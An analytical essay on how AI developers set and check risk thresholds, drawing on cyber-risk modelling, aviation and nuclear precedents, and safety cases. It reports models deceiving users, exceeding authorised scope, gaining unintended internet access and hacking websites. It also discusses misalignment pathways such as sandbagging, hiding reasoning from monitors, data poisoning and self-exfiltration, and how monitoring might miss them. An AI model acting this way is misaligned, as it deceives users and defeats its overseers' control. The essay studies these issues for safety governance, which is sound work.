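To turn this into something testers can measure, the developer needs a model of the attack. Say an attack has four steps, and attackers without the AI model succeed at them 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. They must complete all four, so an attempt succeeds 0.04% of the time, and the limit allows that to rise to 0.09%. Researchers would need about 41,000 simulated attacks with the AI model and another 41,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But if the AI model helps only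 with the first step, the success rate on that step can rise by the same factor of 2.25, from 20% to 45%, which researchers could detect with about 50 people in each group. The developer can then use a 45% success rate on the first step as its capability threshold.

This threshold is too lenient if the AI model helps with several steps. Suppose the developer sets a separate threshold for each of the four steps at 2.25 times its starting rate. A model could stay just below all four thresholds and still make an attack about 26 times (2.25⁴) as likely to succeed. The increase would be about 20 times what the limit allows.

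The AI model might also encourage more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled to 40 and 0.09% of them succeeded, there would be 0.036 successful attacks a year instead of 0.008. The model would have added 0.028 a year, nearly three times the limit, without crossing the 45% threshold.

### The middle of the range or the cautious end

Nobody can be sure that there are 20 attempts a year. If experts think the number could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the same limit leads to very different thresholds.

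| Capable attempts a year | Largest allowed rise in success per attempt | First-step success rate that triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 percentage points | None; even 100% stays within the limit |
| 20 | 0.05 percentage points | 45% |
| 80 | 0.0125 percentage points | 26% |

If the developer uses the middle figure and there are really 80 attempts, a model just below the 45% threshold will add 0.04 attacks a year, four times the limit. If there are really 5, it will add only 0.0025, and the developer may have restricted useful models needlessly.

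With the cautious threshold of 26%, the developer stays within the limit anywhere in the range. But if there are really 5 attempts, it holds the risk to a sixteenth of what the regulator would accept. The test also becomes much more expensive, because researchers need about 700 people in each group to tell a 26% success rate from a 20% one.

Basing the threshold on the middle figure of 20 attempts can allow too much risk. If 5, 20 and 80 attempts are equally likely, the average is 35, and a model at that threshold adds an average of 0.0175 attacks a year, which is over the limit. To meet the limit on average, the developer could allow a rise of only about 0.029 percentage points.

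Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms. By that standard, the average might be good enough for attacks that cut off power for an afternoon, while the cautious end makes more sense for attacks that could kill thousands of people. The cautious end also makes more sense when the developer can't withdraw the model, for example because anyone can download it.

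### How caution adds up

A developer that is cautious at every step can end up with a limit no useful model could meet. Suppose it estimates risk by multiplying four uncertain numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. To be safe, it replaces each number with a higher one that has only a 5% chance of being too low.

If the four errors are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width on a logarithmic scale, each replacement is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Together, the replacements raise the logarithm of the product by 4 × 1.645 = 6.58 of these standard deviations. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √4 = 2 times that of a single factor. The result is therefore 6.58 / 2 = 3.29 standard deviations above the middle, and the chance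 that it is too low is about 1 in 2,000. The developer meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk, but the chance it actually accepted is a hundred times smaller.

The same thing happens when successive reviewers each add a little extra safety, which can turn a reasonable limit into a pursuit of safety without limit. The developer can avoid this by combining the full ranges first and then choosing once how cautious to be. The developer should also check that some plausible test result would let a model pass and another would hold it back. In the example with 5 attempts a year, no result on the first step would trigger safeguards, so testing that step alone would be pointless.

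Google adds a margin at the testing stage by setting an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google said that a later version might reach the dangerous level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. An alert threshold gives a developer time to prepare, as long as capability doesn't jump past both levels between tests.

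### Where the estimates come from

The most detailed public attempt to estimate these numbers comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best-equipped states. Each model combines the four factors from the previous example. To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of attacker tactics.

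They first estimated the risk without useful AI, using past incidents and data from police, government agencies and security companies. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks. One benchmark consists of 40 hacking-competition problems and the other of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a random value from each factor's range and multiplied the values together, which produced a range for the total yearly damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general method.

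For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1. Even so, a developer should expect a wide range for the number of attempts, like the 5 to 80 in the example. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark task became harder. Their estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which are the ones thresholds are meant to identify.

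Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, because finding enough human experts for every scenario is expensive. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often much lower. Their estimates also had less uncertainty than the human ones, especially for more capable AI. A developer that relied on simulated experts could therefore get a lower risk estimate and a narrower range, either of which would make a release easier to justify.

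In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated total risk, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The risk models measure all harm in dollars, even though an attack on infrastructure can kill people. They also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, as if its safeguards had failed. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive employees.

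They still think companies rely too heavily on capability thresholds. A company that never estimates risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether that is enough. That criticism seems right, but given the present uncertainty, it is a better reason to use risk estimates to question a threshold than to replace one.

### What Europe and the developers have adopted

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers most of the five steps. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define measurable "tiers" for each serious risk, based on model capabilities and, optionally, risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the developer has to plan for more capable models. The developer must also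 explain how the tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

The code requires a safety margin, which should allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, and that people get around the safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must tell the EU's AI Office why it reached that conclusion and what would invalidate its reasoning.

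The Code of Practice doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". Two companies could both follow the code while one accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also demonstrate compliance without following the code, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI Office could still raise standards by rejecting weak justifications.

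The leading developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues wanted them to be based on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives figures for what counts as severe harm but not for how likely that harm is allowed to be, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the acceptable level of risk to judgment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company accepts similar amounts of risk in its biological and cyber thresholds, or whether anyone at the company has compared them.

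### What experts said about thresholds

In autumn 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and researchers including some at Oxford invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The table gives their average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

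| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may understate risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from models of how harm could happen | 1.05 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |
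| Risk thresholds should not serve as strict rules, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

The experts only mildly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Respondents from companies were about neutral, averaging −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. But the company averages that Schuett and colleagues publish are all multiples of one twelfth, so this comparison may include as few as 12 people from companies.

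An average of 0.00 on strict rules could mean that most people were undecided or that two camps cancelled each other out. The statement wasn't among the five that divided respondents most, so indecision seems more likely.

The survey can't show whether thresholds work. It had no question on whether they were a good idea, and only about 113 people were still answering by the end. It was also not independent of Koessler and colleagues' proposal, because Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers.

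### One in a billion flight hours

American aviation guidance says that a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The matching European guidance explains the number. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one accident per ten million hours from system faults. They assumed that a plane had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each one occurrence per billion hours. The figure of 100 was a guess, but the accident rate came from records of a kind that AI developers lack.

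Engineers show that a plane meets the limit by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the failure rate of the whole plane, rather than by testing it for billions of hours. If a plane has three control systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent. If a shared fault disables all three once in ten million hours, the plane fails 100 times as often as the limit allows.

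An AI developer might use three safeguards: the model's own refusals, a filter and a monitoring system. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, multiplying the three rates would suggest a one-in-a-billion chance that all three miss the same request. But safeguards can share blind spots, and attackers look for them, so this figure could make the system look far safer than it is.

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires more rigorous development and checking for programs that could do more harm, but it doesn't assign them a failure rate. Software is the part of a plane that most resembles an AI model, and the industry relies on evidence about how engineers built and tested it.

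### The reactor safety goals

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that, for people living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the yearly risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. The commission also uses a figure that is easier to check, one case of serious damage to a reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. This figure is similar to a capability threshold because it limits an earlier event on the path to harm.

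According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission uses its safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements. This is the closest precedent for their proposal that AI companies use risk thresholds to set other rules rather than to decide individual cases.

The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed the comparison with experts from both industries at an AI summit. According to their account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants argued that AI is too new and has too many uses for precise limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

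The history of nuclear power gives that reply some support. In 1975, a government study of American reactors estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world has since had roughly that much experience, with three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right for all reactors, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more. The estimate probably understated the risk worldwide, but not wildly, and people could eventually check it.

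But the engineers in 1975 could count failures of ordinary pumps and valves, even though they had little experience with whole reactors. AI developers have much less to count. If 50 advanced models had each run for three years without a catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the yearly risk was below about 2% per model, and even that assumes new models are as safe as old ones. Recording near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes, would help developers estimate the risk better.

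AI regulators also can't just copy a number from another industry, because the numbers differ so much. In Koessler and colleagues' examples, British authorities consider a yearly chance of one in a million acceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. For tunnels and industrial sites, Swiss authorities consider anything above one in a billion unacceptable, a limit a thousand times lower.

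Some limits also become impossible to use when the harm is large enough. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, and it becomes 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths. For human extinction, it would allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 6 × 10²², which no developer could show it had met.

### Who should set the level

Deciding that one extra attack on a power grid per century is tolerable is a value judgment. The people who make it can leave it to technical experts to work out that this corresponds to a 45% success rate on the first step of an attack.

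Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally decide how much risk is tolerable, because the public would suffer most of the harm while the companies earn the profits. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug companies can't be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They also argue that bodies funded almost entirely by AI developers aren't independent enough to fill this role.

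The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also disagreed that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and people affected by the risks (1.08).

A panel can bring in people whom a regulator might overlook, but voters can't remove its members for choosing badly. So it makes more sense for a panel to advise and for an elected government, or a regulator that answers to one, to decide. Some survey participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. Technical knowledge matters for choosing the test, but people don't need to understand language models to say how often they would accept losing their electricity.

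Developers are better placed to derive the capability threshold because they know their models best. But security agencies know more about how many attackers there are, and a developer making that estimate by itself could choose 5 attempts a year instead of 80. Independent assessors should check both the estimate and the test results. The survey's respondents were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting outer limits and companies setting individual thresholds, perhaps because this gives companies too much discretion.

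Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its own AI companies to stay ahead may set a lenient limit on risk, and people in other countries would share that risk without having a vote. International limits would address this, but countries would have to agree on them first.

Until governments set a level, each developer could publish the one it uses. For example, a company could announce that it would accept one extra grid attack per century and that it assumes 20 attempts a year. A regulator could then reject the accepted rate of attacks, and a security agency could correct the estimate of attempts.

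## Judging whether the target has been met

If a developer's target is that its model causes no more than one extra grid attack per century, checking this directly would take a century. Someone has to judge from indirect evidence, usually before the model's release, whether it will meet the target. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power make this kind of judgment with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

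### How a safety case works

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new AI agent on the company's own servers. The safety case starts with a specific, falsifiable claim, such as "Over the next three months, the agent will not cause damage that takes more than a day to repair." The developer divides this into smaller claims: the agent rarely tries anything harmful, a monitoring system stops it when it does, and engineers can restore whatever it damages. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. Testers might give the agent thousands of realistic tasks, plant harmful actions to see whether the monitor catches them, and wipe a server to time the repair.

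The case also lists doubts, such as whether the test tasks resemble real work and whether the agent can reach the backups. The developer can answer a doubt with more evidence or remove it by changing the plan, for example by keeping the agent away from the backups. Somebody has to accept the risk from any doubt that remains.

Combining separate tests can support a target that no single test can confirm. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that an agent does damage on fewer than one task in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. But if the agent tries nothing harmful in 3,000 trials, and its monitor catches all of 3,000 planted harmful actions, each probably fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same task is below about one in a million. A reviewer should question that independence first, because the smaller number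 of trials is enough only if it holds.

The people who write a safety case often want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed not long before, had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for some 30 years.

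An argument can also be well reasoned but rely on a false claim, so somebody has to check that each safeguard in the argument is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had not spotted the gap earlier and retroactively raised its rating of the risk.

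### OpenAI's guidelines and stage reviews

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer and documenting the risks. According to The Indian Express, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star we are building towards". It said these were hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. The guidelines don't cover how OpenAI uses a model internally or releases it.

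Some of the guidelines would make a flawed safety case less likely to pass. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work, which treats evaluation awareness as a defect in the evidence. Staff should also record dissents and hold pre-mortems, in which they imagine that a training run has gone wrong and work out why. Pre-mortems directly counter the assumption that misled the Nimrod's reviewers.

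As Zvi Mowshowitz describes the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve a run. He would add the board and some technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient case for very advanced AI.

The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described in November narrow what the developer has to show at each stage. Before training, the developer has to show that the model can't escape and do damage, but not yet that outsiders can't misuse it. Each stage can also provide evidence for the next, as when limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed.

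The early reviews matter most for loss of control, because a review just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Commercial pressure is also greater at later reviews, since by then the company has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers.

### The eight claims in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a much more detailed argument about misalignment. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. The misalignment section concerns a model that deliberately uses its access to an organisation's systems in ways that make later catastrophes more likely. It lists eight ways a model could do this, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models,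 escaping with a copy of itself and manipulating governments.

The table paraphrases the claims as Zvi Mowshowitz sets them out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| | Claim | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong "covert capabilities", meaning they can undermine oversight without leaving evidence | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
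| 3 | Models have severe misalignment that shows up in a wide range of situations, and nobody has found it | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that shows up only in particular situations | Low, with less confidence than in claim 3 |
| 5 | Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
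| 7 | The eight pathways cover the danger well enough | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low |

For each of the three kinds of misalignment in claims 2 to 4, the risk is

*P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic adds the three products together. Claim 7 is the reason for treating risk from unlisted pathways as small, and claim 8 covers deliberate engineering. This is a total-risk target in miniature, with words in place of numbers.

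These ratings are hard to multiply because the same words can stand for different probabilities. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything up to 10%. Suppose "somewhat likely" to prevent harm means 60%, so that *U* is 40%. On the intelligence scale, claims 3 and 6 together would then imply a 2% to 8% chance that a severe, widespread misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to prevent the harm. On the climate scale, the chance would be 0% to 4%. Anthropic may well mean something far smaller, but readers can't tell from the wording. The product is also missing a factor, because none of the eight claims includes a rating of *H* for this kind of misalignment.

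### When several claims depend on one

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. It hasn't found signs of severe misalignment, but that is reassuring only if models can't hide them.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that claim 1 is true. If it is true, a model has a 1% chance of being severely misaligned without anyone knowing, and Anthropic would fail to prevent the harm 10% of the time. If it is false, those figures rise to 10% and 80%. The chance of unprevented harm is then

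0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0089,

or about 0.9%, and nine tenths of it comes from the case where claim 1 is false. Someone who averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get only about 0.3%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on claim 1.

Anthropic supports claim 1 with tests in which models were bad at three things: reasoning without writing it down, omitting things from their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. But as the report acknowledges, a model that was good at hiding its abilities might also hide them in these tests. The report also says that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed transcripts from a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute.

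Part of claim 5 depends on Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, and that the company would notice at least one and stop the rest. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 96% chance of catching at least one out of 30. But more attempts don't raise the chance of detection if the model is working somewhere nobody monitors.

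Anthropic has had a failure like this. Mowshowitz points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. The company found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The argument depends on Anthropic noticing, and these incidents are direct evidence about whether it would. They don't refute claim 5, because none of them was a catastrophe and the report is about deliberate harm.

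Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty. Adjusting upward was sensible, though Anthropic gives no rule for how much uncertainty moves a rating by one step. Mowshowitz finds several of the arguments weak, especially the claim that eight pathways are enough, but he also thinks "low" is the right overall rating. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR likewise questioned the report's methodology while affirming that risk was low. People who agree with the rating but don't accept the argument for it are relying on their own judgment, so the safety case has added little.

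### Two years of progress in one

Recently, the hardest thing to judge has been how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, the company will have less and less time to check that each one is safe.

Anthropic can reach the threshold in its policy in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline. The company compares its pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater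 acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, based partly on informal polls. But if AI makes 55% of a project's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

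Anthropic has struggled to show that it is below the threshold. Its February report based its rating of the risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees and unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) had found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer very informative because its models scored close to the top of the scale, so its case relied more on how fast the models were improving.

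Zinner's account of the documents that followed shows how quickly the judgment changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report, covering up to 15 July | Progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | The private version's figures implied a factor of 1.97 |
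| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR had read the unredacted August report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

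The last two entries in the table are consistent because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's future. But a reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression. Anyone who declares a threshold met should say whether the judgment applies to a model, a period or a forecast.

### A reading of 1.97

Reporting a result of 1.97 as "less than a factor of 2" is literally true but hides how close the result was to the threshold. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.2 and normally distributed errors, the threshold is only (2 − 1.97)/0.2 = 0.15 standard errors above the reading. With no other information, there is about a 44% chance that the true value is 2 or more.

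The standard error of 0.2 is only an illustration. METR also published a broader assessment on 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The chance that the true factor is at least 2 is a little under 40%, based on a rough calculation from that interval.

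The choice of method can matter more than the statistical error. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. With a standard error of 0.2, that estimate leaves only about a 0.1% chance that the true factor is 2 or more, whereas the odds are nearly even if the analysis ignores the jump.

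METR replied that it had varied the statistical methods, benchmarks and models, and that almost every version of the analysis showed progress about twice as fast. It also had evidence besides the benchmark scores, but Anthropic redacted most of it. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade.

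Speed is also only part of the definition. Suppose there is a 44% chance that progress has doubled, an 80% chance that AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and an 80% chance that the trend would lead to more acceleration. If these are independent, the chance that Anthropic meets all three conditions is only about 28%. This might help explain why researchers leaned towards "not crossed" despite a figure of 1.97. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had been key to keeping it going. In November, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

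### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was easier to judge

OpenAI had a clearer decision to make in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorised scope by continuing tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

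OpenAI could observe this misbehaviour directly, whereas Anthropic had to infer a rate of progress from a few models and compare it with a past in which AI hadn't helped. OpenAI could also compare two models on similar tests, so any bias affecting both equally would cancel out.

A bad test result is also harder to explain away than a good one. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, but that is a less natural explanation when it deceives people. It is still a possible one, since Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's models ignored warnings more often in tests than in real use.

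OpenAI would have lost relatively little if holding back GPT-6.1 Astra had been a mistake. Its predecessor was less than a month old, and the company hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored holding the model back, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was unsafe but very profitable.

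Comparing a model with its predecessor also can't show that either is safe enough, so the developer still needs an absolute limit on deception. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been as deceptive as GPT-6 Astra, it would have passed this comparison even if both deceived users too often.

### Who has to prove what

When a measurement falls close to a threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the standard error is 0.2 and whoever has the burden must be 95% confident.

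| Rule | Acceleration at which Anthropic must treat the threshold as crossed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic must prove that it is below the threshold | About 1.67 or more |
| Whichever side is more likely wins | 2 or more |
| Critics must prove that Anthropic is above the threshold | About 2.33 or more |

At 1.97, Anthropic would have to act under the first rule but not under the other two. More data would narrow the gap between the rules, but somebody has to choose one in the meantime. It seems fair to make the company prove that it is below the threshold, because it makes most of the profit and has most of the evidence, including data that outsiders are not allowed to see.

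### Which mistake is worse

Another way to choose is to compare the costs of being wrong. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the company has crossed the threshold, it should act when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A false alarm might mean paying for extra security and monitoring a few months early. A miss could let models speed up research before the company has those protections. At a probability of 44%, the company should act if a miss would be more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and it seems very likely that it would be.

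Even this rule can lead to a pursuit of safety without limit. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act at a reading of about 1.73. If it is a million times as bad, the company should act at about 1.05, when progress has hardly sped up, so the threshold would serve no purpose. A developer can avoid this by matching the response to the probability, taking modest measures such as better record-keeping when it is low and pausing only when it is high.

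### Whether forecasts count

Anthropic's policy sensibly allows the company to declare the threshold met based on what it expects, because a change in pace can take months to show up clearly in measurements. Suppose ordinary progress is one point a month on a capability index, and a typical score is off by three points. If the pace doubles in January, the newest model will be only three points above the old trend by April, which is no more than the usual error. By July the gap will be six points and fairly convincing, but the company will already have made a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months.

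Anthropic recognised this problem in its prospectus, warning on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards and adding on 2 November that this had already happened. Waiting for a clear measurement would therefore have repeated a known mistake.

Forecasts are a problem because outsiders can't check them when the company makes the decision. The November filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Conversely, a company could predict that next year's safeguards will make this year's risk acceptable.

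It therefore makes sense to accept weaker evidence for a forecast that leads to more precautions than for one that leads to fewer. The company should also publish predictions that outsiders can score later, such as the index value it expects by a certain date. If the value turns out much lower, the company can revise its view of the threshold, and readers can better judge how much to trust its next forecast.

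A company can have mixed motives for publishing even a cautious forecast. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the filing of 10 November was part of a share offering that could value Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every serious risk, but investors may also like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. Nothing suggests that either motive decided the determination, but it is odd that it appeared in a share prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

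The declaration also didn't immediately change what Anthropic was doing. In the filing, the company says it is "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of AI development and systematic alignment assessments, but no automatic pause. OpenAI's judgment about GPT-6.1 Astra did have an immediate effect, although the company never declared that the model had crossed a published threshold.

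### What outsiders may see

METR had far more access than outside evaluators usually get. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw internal benchmark scores, computing figures and staff surveys, interviewed about 15 key employees, and then wrote a report of about 100 pages. In exchange for the access, Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

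Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

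His argument is a good reason to hide research methods, but a much weaker reason to hide the result. METR published the 1.97 figure without explaining how to train a better model. Anthropic could have published it in August with a margin of error, and readers would have known that the company was very close to its threshold.

When evidence has to stay secret, someone outside the company should be able to say whether the secrecy is justified. Anthropic (2025) did something like this for its pilot risk report by showing METR all the redacted text and asking it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A stronger version would let the evaluator publish that opinion even if the company disagreed.

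The evaluator's independence matters too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. A company that dislikes a review can refuse access next time. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to give evaluators access, and regulators could also read the unredacted report themselves.

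## Revising the target

A developer has to set its target before it knows how its next models will behave, who will attack them or how well its tests will work, so parts of the target will turn out to be wrong. When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By the time Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, models could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks.

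But a developer that is free to change its target can also set it to whatever its latest model achieves. Suppose a company allows one dangerous answer per 1,000 attacks, and its new model gives 1.3. The company decides that the old limit was stricter than necessary and raises it to 1.3. If each of the next four models is another 30% worse and the company responds in the same way, the limit rises to 3.7 (1.3⁵), nearly four times the original, without anyone having proposed so large an increase.

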